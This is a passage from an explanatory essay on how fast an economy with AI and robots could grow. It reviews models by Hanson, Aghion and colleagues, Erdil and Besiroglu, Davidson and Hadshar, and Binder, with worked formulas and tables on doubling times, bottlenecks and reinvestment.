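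### Hanson's calculation

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2001), models the change from an economy where people do most jobs to one where machines do. Every job in the model makes the others more valuable. For example, a computer that keeps a factory's accounts makes the factory's machinists more useful. Within a single job, however, a computer can replace a person.

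In Hanson's model, machines first take the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage. While machines do only a few jobs, wages rise with output, because people in the remaining jobs benefit from the cheaper work machines do. Once machines do most jobs, wages fall along with the price of the machines that could do the same work. The change could be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

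Hanson's growth rates follow from a formula:

g = (t + hn + mp) / (1 − k − m).

The values are:

- t, the yearly improvement in general technology, is 1%.
- n, the growth of the human population, is 1.5%.
- p, the rate at which computer prices fall, is about 35% a year, so that they halve every two years.
- k, the weight of ordinary capital in production, is 0.5.
- h and m, the weights of human workers and of computers, are 0.25 and 0.02 before the change. Afterwards machines do the human jobs too, so h is 0 and m is 0.27.

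Growth is 4.3% a year before the change and 45% after it, which shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months.

Hanson's model overstates growth in some ways, because it assumes that nothing wears out and that new machines are ready for work immediately. It understates growth in others, because it assumes that doubling all inputs raises output by only 71% and that faster growth does not speed up technical progress. When Hanson let technology improve with production experience, reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. The result is too sensitive to this weight to be a good basis for a forecast.

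For robots, the most doubtful assumption is that machine workers get cheaper as quickly as computers. A robot also contains gears, motors and metal. The next table keeps Hanson's other figures, including the price of ordinary computers, and changes only how fast machine workers get cheaper:

| Price of a machine worker | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 2 years (Hanson's case) | 45% | 1.5 years |
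| Halves every 5 years | 22% | 3.1 years |
| Halves every 10 years | 15% | 4.7 years |
| Does not fall | 7% | 9.4 years |

Most of the acceleration therefore comes from falling prices. If prices stayed constant, growth would still rise from 4.3% to 7%, because the machine workforce could expand with output, but few people would call 7% growth explosive.

Hanson supported the result with his earlier projection from economic history that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. That has not happened. In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek find no rise in the growth rate. They also report that one of them, in unfinished work, has found little sign of a take-off in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

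### When some tasks need people

Hanson also considered an economy that always keeps some jobs for people, for instance because customers like human service. If those jobs have a weight of 0.05 in production, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The effect is mild because the model combines jobs in a way that keeps the share of income spent on machine work constant, however cheap that work becomes.

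Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that the remaining human tasks could hold growth back much more. They build on a 1967 observation by the economist William Baumol. When one industry becomes very productive, its goods get cheap and its share of spending often falls, while industries that improve more slowly, such as health care, take up more of the economy. Growth then depends on work that is "essential and yet hard to improve".

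The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily producers or buyers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. If σ is 1, spending shares stay constant, as in Hanson's model. If σ is below 1, whatever becomes cheaper gets a smaller share of spending.

Suppose an economy combines machine work x and human work z, with equal weights:

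Y = (½x^ρ + ½z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Everything starts at 1, and human work stays there while machine work grows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the machine work | With 100 times | With unlimited machine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited machine work only doubles output. Estimates for capital and labour in the United States mostly lie between 0.45 and 0.87, according to a survey that Erdil and Besiroglu cite. These estimates come from an economy in which machines do only some of the work, so they may not apply to one with capable robots.

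Computing fits Baumol's pattern. Computers have spread into nearly every kind of work, yet spending on them is still modest, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. Trammell and Korinek put information-processing equipment at less than 2% of American output in 2024. If robots followed the same path, they could become extremely cheap and common without making the economy grow much faster.

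### Moving everyone to the twentieth task

The example with equal weights leaves the number of people doing human work unchanged. In practice, workers replaced by machines can move to the jobs that remain.

Suppose building a robot takes twenty tasks, with one worker on each, and extra work on one task cannot make up for too little work on another. If machines become able to do nineteen of the tasks, the nineteen freed workers can join the one on the twentieth, and together they can do it twenty times as often. Robot output can therefore rise twentyfold, provided there are enough machines to do the work of 380 people on the other nineteen tasks.

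The expansion is larger if tasks can partly replace one another. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a formula for this, which gives the following limits when machine work is unlimited:

| Share of tasks that people still do | No substitution | Elasticity of one third | Elasticity of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |

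Output could still expand very greatly despite bottlenecks of this kind, provided the freed workers can do the remaining task. If the task requires an experienced toolmaker, most of them cannot do it at first. If training doubled the number of toolmakers every five years, output would grow by about 14% a year, no matter how many machines were available.

Sites must also be able to share workers for the tasks that remain. In Timothy Lee's example of an almost fully automated mine in Chile, somebody still has to be on site. If twenty such mines each need one person for three minutes an hour, those twenty people are idle most of the time, but they cannot staff a twenty-first mine unless they can work remotely. Some bottlenecks do not depend on labour at all, since more staff cannot shorten a 10,000-hour endurance test for a reducer or create more ore.

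Even where the reply holds, it describes a one-time expansion. A twentyfold rise in output amounts to about 30% growth a year if it takes ten years, but only 10% if it takes thirty. After that, output can grow only as fast as people get better at the last task, unless machines learn to do it too.

### How long the last tasks might take

Automation can go on for centuries without speeding up growth. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, growth is steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of one half, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year produces long-run growth of 2%, close to what rich countries have experienced. Automating 10% a year would produce 20% growth, as long as capital kept up. The growth rate therefore depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, so a large share of automated tasks is not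 enough to make growth fast.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used American history to estimate that speed. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If firms had automated nothing further after 1950, but machines and workers had still improved as they did, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. These figures are rough, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to measure which tasks firms automated in each year.

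The forecasts depend heavily on which part of the past they extend. If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, and the equations give infinite income around 2060. In both versions, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but the explosion comes only after machines have taken over the last human tasks.

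*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that new ideas in this model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would concentrate their research on whatever was holding them back. The criticism is fair, since solving a bottleneck is very profitable. But money and attention do not guarantee a quick solution. Tesla, for example, is still having trouble with its humanoid robot's hands.

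A lack of data may be one reason for slow progress. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn a task from data that only production can generate. A robot that sorts parts in a car plant creates records that make the next robot better at sorting, so more robots do the job and produce more records. Data from one task can also help with similar ones, so automation may spread from warehouses to factories that need the same movements.

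If the amount of capital is fixed, the last stage is slow because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. In a simple case, it might be 10% after ten years, 5% after twenty and still 1% after a hundred. Machines could do these remaining tasks, but people keep them because machines are more productive elsewhere. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate, growth becomes explosive even if tasks are hard to replace, while wages stagnate in the long run.

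Difficult substitution between tasks makes bottlenecks more damaging, but in their model it can also help remove them. If tasks replace one another easily and additional data soon lose their value, owners may put most of their machines into the tasks with the best data. Other tasks then never generate enough data for automation. Difficult substitution avoids this outcome because the economy has to keep performing the neglected tasks, which generates data about them.

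Data accumulate only when robots are at work, so weak demand could slow technical progress as well as sales. Firms may also collect the wrong mix of data, since each ignores how its production helps others to automate. This benefit to other firms is an external economy, like the one that a growing robot industry gets from cheaper reducers.

### Two reviews of the arguments

Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would greatly speed up growth in almost all the models they compare. Natural resources reduce the speed-up but do not eliminate it. If general technology improves by 1% a year, growth settles at 1.5% a year in an ordinary economy where capital receives a third of income. At the same rate of improvement, growth would settle at 20% a year if machines replaced labour and resources kept a 5% share of income.

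This calculation assumes that capital can replace resources well enough to keep the resource share constant. That share is now below 5% and not clearly rising. If good substitutes ran out, it would rise towards 100%, and growth would depend on how quickly engineers learned to use less material. Trammell and Korinek expect a long period of fast growth before that point. We can infer from today's low share that resources are cheap at present rates of use, but not how quickly mines could increase production in a boom.

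Erdil and Besiroglu ask a narrower question: could AI that can do most or all human work make yearly world output grow by more than 30%? They consider nine objections and judge how likely each one is to prevent this:

| Objection | Their main answer | Chance of preventing 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Restrictions would have to last for decades across most of the world | 10–33% |
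| Land, energy or equipment will run short | Land and sunlight leave room for at least a hundredfold expansion | 10–33% |
| Automation will take decades | The last tasks bring the largest gains, so growth speeds up near the end | 10–33% |
| AI will not reliably do what people want | Supervision would leave some tasks to people, but output could still rise greatly | 10–33% |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Later corrections to national output show no regular bias | 10–33% |
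| Research will become too hard | More AI workers can raise output without new ideas | 1–10% |
| People will prefer human services | Output could still rise a thousandfold or more | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them let investment multiply the workforce | 1–10% |
| Physics sets limits | People use about 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu give no single objection more than a one-in-three chance of holding, but because there are many objections, they consider explosive growth this century only about as likely as not, even if such AI arrives. If the objections were independent, the chance that at least one held would be between 43% and 91%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the true figure is lower because if one objection fails, others are likely to fail too. For example, very capable AI would help with several bottlenecks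 at once.

The percentages are judgements, and the answer about equipment seems the weakest for robot production. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so 30% would only require doubling the best rate. But China could import machines and copy methods from richer countries. American aircraft production grew far faster in wartime, but it drew workers, metal and machine tools away from other industries. An economy in which every industry expands at once can't rely on richer countries or draw resources from other industries in these ways.

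### Who owns the machines and who buys their output

All these growth rates depend on saving. In the formula g = sA − d, the economy grows only if s exceeds d/A. If A is one third and wear is 5%, owners have to reinvest more than 15% of output for the economy to grow. For the robot in the starting example, the threshold was half of its earnings.

Automation could raise or lower saving. People who live mainly on income from capital now save a larger share of their income than people who live mainly on wages, so moving income from workers to machine owners might raise s. But many owners are retired and may prefer to spend the money. High returns could also raise or lower saving, since they reward it but let people reach a given level of wealth while saving less. Trammell and Korinek show that, if A keeps rising, saving is unlikely to fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, unless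 people lose interest in additional consumption quickly enough as they get richer.

Edhan and Hellman therefore distinguish technical self-replication from financial self-sustenance, which they call "breakaway". Breakaway requires that saving from the income of capital and machine workers at least cover the cost of maintaining the system and automating the next tasks.

In the following invented example, owners save 40% of their income and workers save 10%:

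| Billions of dollars a year | Before further automation | After further automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 96 |
| Income of capital and machine workers | 50 | 63 |
| Wages | 50 | 33 |
| Saving by owners | 20 | 25.2 |
| Saving by workers | 5 | 3.3 |
| Cost of upkeep and the next step | 23 | 24 |
| Balance without workers' saving | −3 | +1.2 |

In Edhan and Hellman's model, an economy may at first need workers' savings to pay for the next step of automation. They prove that further automation can end this need even though total output has fallen by 4%, because income has moved to people who reinvest more of it. An economy's ability to pay for automation without workers' savings therefore doesn't show that automation has made it richer.

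Breakaway can also be temporary. In the simplest version of their model, the cost of automating another 1% of all tasks rises as fewer human tasks remain. It is five times as high when machines do 90% of tasks as when they do 50%. If one step doesn't generate enough new saving to cover the higher cost of the next, the system will again depend on workers' savings, at a time when wages may be shrinking.

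The test leaves out the risk that robots stand idle for lack of customers. Falling wages need not cause this, because the income that workers lose goes to machine owners, who can spend it on consumption or more machines. The risk arises if owners want neither. Fanuc, for example, could afford more factories but expected too little demand to justify building them.

An economy could avoid this for some time by using machines to build more machines, but the value of those machines ultimately depends on what they can do for people. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can fully replace workers in making machines but not in making consumer goods. If capital has a weight of one third in consumer production, consumption grows by only 10% a year when the machine stock grows by 30%. Robot production would sustain itself in physical terms, but each additional robot would add less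 to consumption than the last, so owners might decide to build fewer.

Ownership affects both saving and demand. Hanson notes that if people kept a constant share of the capital, they could get much richer while wages collapsed. With broad ownership, the income from robots would reach many people who still want better housing, food or care, so robots would have more useful work to do. Those people would probably also save a smaller share of their income than a few very rich owners would, which would slow the growth of the robot stock.

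## Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of how fast robots could double

The saving rate sets how much of a robot fleet's output goes into new robots. Growth also depends on how long the fleet takes to produce output equal to its own value, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated for Forethought in May 2025. They call their work a "rough research note" and have less confidence than usual in its methods. Their main estimate is that robots and factories could at first double in about a year, and that later doublings would take less and less time.

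The estimate assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and that permits and other human factors do not delay construction. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen some time after AI can do most office and research work, because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect and robots improve more slowly than AI. They guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years.

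### From directed workers to very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and giving each one advice. Then robots replace the workers, and factories can make more factories without human labour. Finally, machines become very small, because small things are faster to build.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the first stage to raise physical output about tenfold:

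| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workers become more productive | 2 | The very best manual workers produce 1.6–1.9 times the average |
| Firms become better organised | 3 | Top firms are 1.7–3.7 times as productive as the average |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | 2 | A guess |

The product is 12, which they round down to 10. The 12 is probably too high, because some firms are more productive because they have better workers, so the first two rows partly count the same difference twice. The workers would also have to share the existing machines. In the standard growth model, where output rises with the two-thirds power of labour, twice as many workers who are each twice as good produce 2.5 times as much, not four times. That reduces the product from 12 to about 7.6.

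A commenter on Forethought's note added that metal and chemical plants, which supply the materials for robots, already run around the clock, so better workers would not get much more out of them. Even a true tenfold gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. But it could help build the first large robot fleets.

### A first doubling time from factory equipment

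For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods. The one they trust more treats American manufacturing as a single factory that can make more factories. In 2022, manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value added, which is sales minus the materials and services it bought. (The note has "billions" instead of "trillions", an obvious slip.) At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth.

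Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Tesla built one in Shanghai in less than a year. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of new equipment, but the robots replacing it would also cost money. They think it matters more that automated factories could run day and night. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that the doubling time would be about one year or less.

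The next table uses the growth formula to show how much each adjustment matters. Each row adds an assumption to the rows above it. The 10% rate of wear and the cost of robots are illustrative, and the 100-hour week is a commenter's rough figure for light manufacturing.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Owners reinvest all value added | 48% | 1.4 years |
| A tenth of the equipment wears out each year | 38% | 1.8 years |
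| Robots cost as much as the workers they replace, half of value added | 14% | 4.9 years |
| Factories run 168 hours a week instead of 100 | 30% | 2.3 years |
| AI doubles productivity | 71% | 1.0 year |

The one-year figure is therefore plausible, but in this version it depends on AI getting twice as much out of the same equipment. Without that gain, doubling takes more than two years. The calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. Binder's input–output method includes such suppliers and still gives roughly annual doubling, according to Forethought's July 2026 podcast *How fast is post AGI growth*.

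### A first doubling time from what a robot earns

The second method starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider this too fast, because today's price includes only a small share of the factory's cost. If a factory lasts ten years, the price of each year's robots covers a tenth of that cost. But for the number of robots to double in a year, the industry has to pay for a whole new factory in that year, so this part of a robot's cost rises tenfold.

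Suppose factories and equipment account for $20,000 of the robot's price. With a doubling time of 13 months, that part rises to about $183,000 and the total price to $263,000, which is what the robot earns in that time. If factories and equipment accounted for the entire price, the doubling time would be about two years. Doubling in five months would also require builders to finish factories within weeks.

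These corrections bring the estimate to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it, assuming that half of a robot's cost pays for human thinking that AI could do almost for free. That share seems high for a machine full of gears and motors. The estimate also depends on the robot doing six people's work. If it did only 75% of one person's work, as *Models Matter* estimates for a present-day robot arm running all day, it would take more than three years to earn back its price.

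As a cross-check, Davidson and Hadshar point out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Early robot production could also take over existing plants, as in Todd's car-factory estimate. But the solar, smartphone and electric car industries could each draw on a much larger economy. The appendix's final estimate is a doubling time of "a few years", somewhat longer than the one year in the main text. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots took six years.

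Both methods assume that owners reinvest everything. In reply to a comment, one of the authors noted that people now consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%, and that robots would take five times as long to double if this continued. Wear makes the difference larger. If a tenth of the robots wore out each year, a fleet that could double in one year with full reinvestment would take about twelve years at 20%. Robot owners would probably reinvest much more than 20% if returns were as high as Davidson and Hadshar expect.

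### Why each doubling might be faster than the last

If nothing wears out and earnings stay the same, halving the cost of a robot doubles the growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar therefore looked for learning curves. They found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures from other industries:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
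| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |

They settled on one to five doublings for robots. The figure for the whole economy, three, corresponds to a cost reduction of about 20% per doubling. With that learning rate and a first doubling time of one year, a fleet of a million robots would grow like this:

| Doubling | Robots at the start | Cost of a robot | Time needed |
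|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 million | $100,000 | 12 months |
| Second | 2 million | $80,000 | 9.6 months |
| Third | 4 million | $64,000 | 7.7 months |
| Fourth | 8 million | $51,200 | 6.1 months |

The first three doublings take 29 months in total, compared with 36 months at a constant cost. Learning makes little difference at first, but the effect builds up. If the pattern never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years and the number of robots would become infinite, so the pattern has to stop before then.

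Davidson and Hadshar expect that limit to be energy. If robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each needed 100 watts, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is about a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025, or 30 doublings. If the doubling time fell by 20% with each doubling, it would by then be about 11 hours. It would be about six days at the slow end of their range and less than a second at the fast end. No factory could copy human-sized machines in a second, so the learning curve must flatten long before that. One of the two agreed in the comments that such curves probably level off near the limits of a given technology.

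Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar took days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could double. A commenter objected that engineers might do better than evolution. One author conceded that it was wrong to call this an upper bound on speed, but added that flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so the true limit could be faster or slower.

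Another commenter estimated that most organisms use only about 1 megajoule per kilogram of growth, because their food contains ready-made compounds, while machinery made from ore takes about 100. The author replied that duckweed grows quickly on sunlight, but duckweed gets its materials from air and water, which don't need smelting.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's robot as an investment

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Davidson and Hadshar's colleagues at Forethought, had made a similar argument a few months earlier in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In their example, a $100,000 humanoid robot does the work of five people and earns $225,000 a year after running costs of $25,000. If owners could put each month's earnings straight into new robots, the fleet would double in less than four months.

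MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "soft lower bound" on growth, because outside investors could also pay for new robots. A thousand such robots would earn enough in a year to buy 2,250 more. An extra $1 billion from investors would buy another 10,000. With enough outside money, only the speed of manufacturing would limit growth at first.

Davidson and Hadshar illustrate the doubling speed with a separate example. In it, an automated factory takes two years to build another one, and three-quarters of the factories do this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years, which is several times longer than the robots could take to pay for themselves.

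Outside money therefore cannot guarantee the faster rate. If robot makers cannot build enough robots, investors will bid up the price. At $500,000, the same robot would take 2.2 years to pay for itself. Even then, parts suppliers might hesitate to expand, as Leaderdrive did.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mass production to make robots much cheaper. If humanoids followed the learning curve of solar panels, a 100,000-fold increase in production would cut their cost by 97.5%, from $100,000 to $2,500. At Laifual's 2025 prices, a set of 20 strain wave reducers alone would cost $1,700. A $2,500 robot would therefore require much cheaper reducers or a design that uses fewer of them.

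### When robots become common

A billion robots could not all earn $225,000 a year, and falling earnings would offset at least part of the gain from the learning curve. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling and earnings fall by 10%, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. If earnings instead fall by 30%, each doubling takes 14% longer than the one before.

Falling robot earnings matter less if robots also make robots. Suppose the price of robot work halves. If robot work accounts for the entire cost of a new robot, that cost also halves and the payback time stays the same. But if half of the cost is for materials whose price does not fall, the robot becomes only 25% cheaper and its payback time rises by half. How much this objection matters therefore depends largely on the inputs that robots cannot make more of.

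### Mines, copper and land

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that resource shortages would stop the growth. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or learned to mine poorer ores. A commenter on Forethought's note replied that for most of history, a shortage of good land did hold populations back. Since output has grown 10,000- to 100,000-fold over the past 10,000 years, the commenter would be surprised if resources ran short within the next tenfold expansion. The commenter would be less surprised by a shortage within the next thousandfold expansion, but still thought it less likely than not. One of the authors agreed that raw materials are hard to replace, but thought that a richer economy could spend more on obtaining them.

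The time it takes to open new mines may be a bigger problem than quantity. According to another commenter on Forethought's note, exploration for a new mine typically takes more than ten years, planning and licensing almost two, and construction 2.6. The author replied that a three-year construction time does not limit the economy to one doubling every three years, because builders could start enough mines to multiply capacity eightfold in each three-year period.

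This answer works, but it ties up money in unfinished mines. If output doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, the mines under construction must always have seven times the capacity of those in operation. If builders spread their spending evenly over the three years, they will have spent about 2.4 times as much on the unfinished mines as on the working ones. An economy could afford this if mines were a few per cent of its capital. It could not make up for ten years of exploration in the same way, so early growth would have to rely on deposits that geologists already know about.

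MacAskill and Moorhouse use copper as an example. Solar farms covering 2% of the oceans could supply about 100 times the energy that people use today, but would need 20 billion tonnes of copper. Known and estimated deposits contain about 6.6 billion tonnes. The rest could come from ordinary rock, which is 0.006% copper, so each kilogram of copper would require about 17 tonnes of rock. The world would not run out, but copper could become much more expensive unless engineers replaced it with aluminium.

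Davidson and MacAskill returned to natural resources in January 2026, in the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They made a case for weekly doubling times and argued that self-improvement is more likely to take off in physical industry than in software. One reason, given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is that better software eventually needs more computers, whereas an industry that builds its own factories can expand until natural resources run short. Their argument therefore depends even more on how cheaply robots can obtain those resources.

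### Learning curves without a larger economy outside

Solar panels became cheaper while their makers were a small part of the economy and could hire workers and buy glass without raising wages or glass prices very much. If all industries expanded at once, input prices might rise and cancel part of the gain. For example, if a robot maker learns to use 20% less of every input with each doubling, but those inputs become 10% more expensive, the cost falls by only 12% per doubling. It then takes 5.4 doublings for the cost to halve, just outside the range that Davidson and Hadshar consider likely.

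Their figure for the whole economy partly answers this objection, since it includes the suppliers. But it is based on research spending, not the number of goods produced. Davidson and Hadshar assume that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots does. The figure for computer chips looks strange for the same reason. If it were an ordinary learning curve, chips would get 97% cheaper with each doubling of production, while the usual estimate is 20–30%.

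Very capable AI could instead lower costs by learning more from each robot built. One commenter expected this to make the whole learning curve steeper. The author thought that learning ten times as much per robot would instead cause a one-time drop in costs, as if the industry had already built ten times as many robots. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, that drop would be about half. The author accepted that AI might also keep learning after human engineers had run out of ideas.

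### Solar panels that must repay their energy

A commenter on Forethought's note argued that a solar-powered factory cannot double in less than a year, because a panel takes one to four years to produce the energy needed to make another. But new panels can help power production as soon as they are running, so if all their energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could double in 0.7 to 2.8 years. If half the energy went to the steel, robots and factories that a growing industry also needs, doubling would take 1.4 to 5.5 years, and batteries for cloudy weather would add to that.

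This is a serious objection to annual doubling with today's panels, but it would not apply at the start, because robot factories could first buy electricity from existing power stations. Wind power may also avoid the problem, as one study put the energy payback time of a wind turbine in Brazil at only about half a year. Much of the energy needed to make a solar panel goes into the glass, so thin films could have a shorter payback time if they could withstand the weather.

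Another commenter made a similar calculation for machinery in general. Making a kilogram of equipment takes about 100 megajoules, and working equipment uses 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. A machine running at 10 watts per kilogram uses as much energy as it takes to make another one in about four months, and at 1 watt this takes about three years. Davidson and Hadshar's one-year estimate falls within this range, but only equipment that uses more than about 3 watts per kilogram around the clock would reach that energy total within a year.

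## Binder's calculation from US input–output tables

A growing robot fleet needs many inputs besides the energy that goes into solar panels, and Davidson and Hadshar's factory estimate left most of them out. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, includes them in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series from 2026. Binder used official records of what each American industry buys and owns to work out how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The economy would double in about a year, but only once it had shifted towards heavy industry.

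### What the tables record

An input–output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The column for aluminium, for example, shows how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of aluminium. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the latest full table covers 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

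The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how quickly industry could rearm.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. At this maximum growth rate, every industry expands equally fast. If steel output grew more slowly than machinery output, machine makers would eventually run short of steel.

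### An economy with two industries

Imagine an economy that makes only parts and robots, with robots doing all the work. The figures are invented:

| | Parts making | Robot making |
|---|---|---|
| Parts used per dollar of output | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Value of robots needed per dollar of yearly output | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Robots that wear out each year | 10% | 10% |

Parts makers use some parts themselves, so each dollar of parts leaves $0.80 for robot makers. A dollar of robots contains $0.50 of parts, so the parts industry has to make $0.50/0.80 = $0.625 of parts to supply that $0.50. Making those parts occupies $0.625 of robots, and robot making occupies another $0.50, for a total of $1.125.

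A fleet worth $1.125 therefore makes $1 of new robots a year, or 89% of its own value. After wear of 10%, it grows by 79% a year and doubles in 0.9 years. With p for the yearly output of parts and r for that of robots, the calculation is

p = 0.2p + 0.5r

r = (g + 0.1)(p + 0.5r).

The first equation shares out the parts. The second shares out the robots, which either replace worn-out ones or enlarge the fleet.

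If parts making needs twice as much capital, $2 of robots per dollar of yearly output, the fleet needed to make $1 of robots a year rises to $1.75. Growth falls to 47% a year and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years. The whole economy grows more slowly because parts suppliers need more equipment, even though robot makers are as efficient as before and a robot contains the same parts.

With hundreds of industries, the same two equations become

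x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists every industry's output, A contains what industries buy from one another, B contains the equipment and buildings they need, and D contains the yearly replacement of what wears out. The maximum growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of outputs balances the equation.

### From two industries to 398

Binder's main table has 398 industries, to which he added robots and data centres. Their capital includes about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings and $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power stations. A robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers, because it works nearly all the time. A computer server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the mental work of about 130 workers.

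The table shows the maximum annual growth rate as *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds each assumption in turn. "Emergency use" means that plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Plants run as now | Emergency use | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers replace labour, at a cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
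| Mining, oil and gas need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment waits one month and new buildings six | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These are continuous rates, so 0.59 means output grows by about 80% in a year and doubles in 1.2 years. Once people consume part of the output, the doubling time at emergency use is 2.2 years.

The last row uses a standard formula for how much a society should save, which reduces growth from g to (g − ρ)/η. ρ is higher when people are more impatient, and η is higher when extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. Setting ρ to 10% a year and η to 1.5 reproduces the figures in the table. Binder expects rivalry to push saving up. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half. After two years, the first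 would be producing more than twice as much as the second.

The price of robots has little effect on growth. In the fastest-growing mix, robot making accounts for only 1.4% of output, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and output would still double in a year and a half.

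That expensive case is close to what robots cost now. Binder's robot costs $7,500 for each worker it replaces. *Models Matter* estimates that a working arm costs about $60,000 and does 75% of a worker's job, which comes to $80,000 per worker replaced. So even at today's cost per unit of work, a robot fleet could grow quickly if the robots could do every job. The computing figure is less certain because it depends on an estimate of the brain's processing power, which has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000.

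Other rich countries give similar results. Using a coarser table with 45 industries and assuming labour is free, Binder found maximum growth rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with 0.54 for the United States. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look wrong.

### Why the first doubling is slow

The American economy could not start growing at these rates, because it makes too little machinery and metal. Machinery would have to rise from its current 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

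In the two-industry economy, the wrong mix of robots slows growth. In the fastest-growing mix, a fleet worth $112.5 million has $62.5 million of its robots in parts making and builds $100 million of robots a year. If only $22.5 million of the robots can make parts, they make $22.5 million of parts a year and use a fifth of them, which leaves enough for $36 million of robots. Four-fifths of the robots in robot making then stand idle. After allowing for wear, the fleet grows at 22% a year instead of 79%.

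Binder first estimates the delay with a simple model. An automated sector with capital K reinvests everything it makes and grows at the maximum rate g. The rest of the economy has a constant output Y and invests a share i of it in the automated sector every year:

dK/dt = gK + iY.

Starting from nothing, the automated sector's capital after t years is

K = (iY/g)(e^(gt) − 1).

Let v be the capital needed for one dollar of yearly output. The economy's total output has doubled when the automated sector also produces Y, which takes capital of vY. Solving for t gives

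t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/i).

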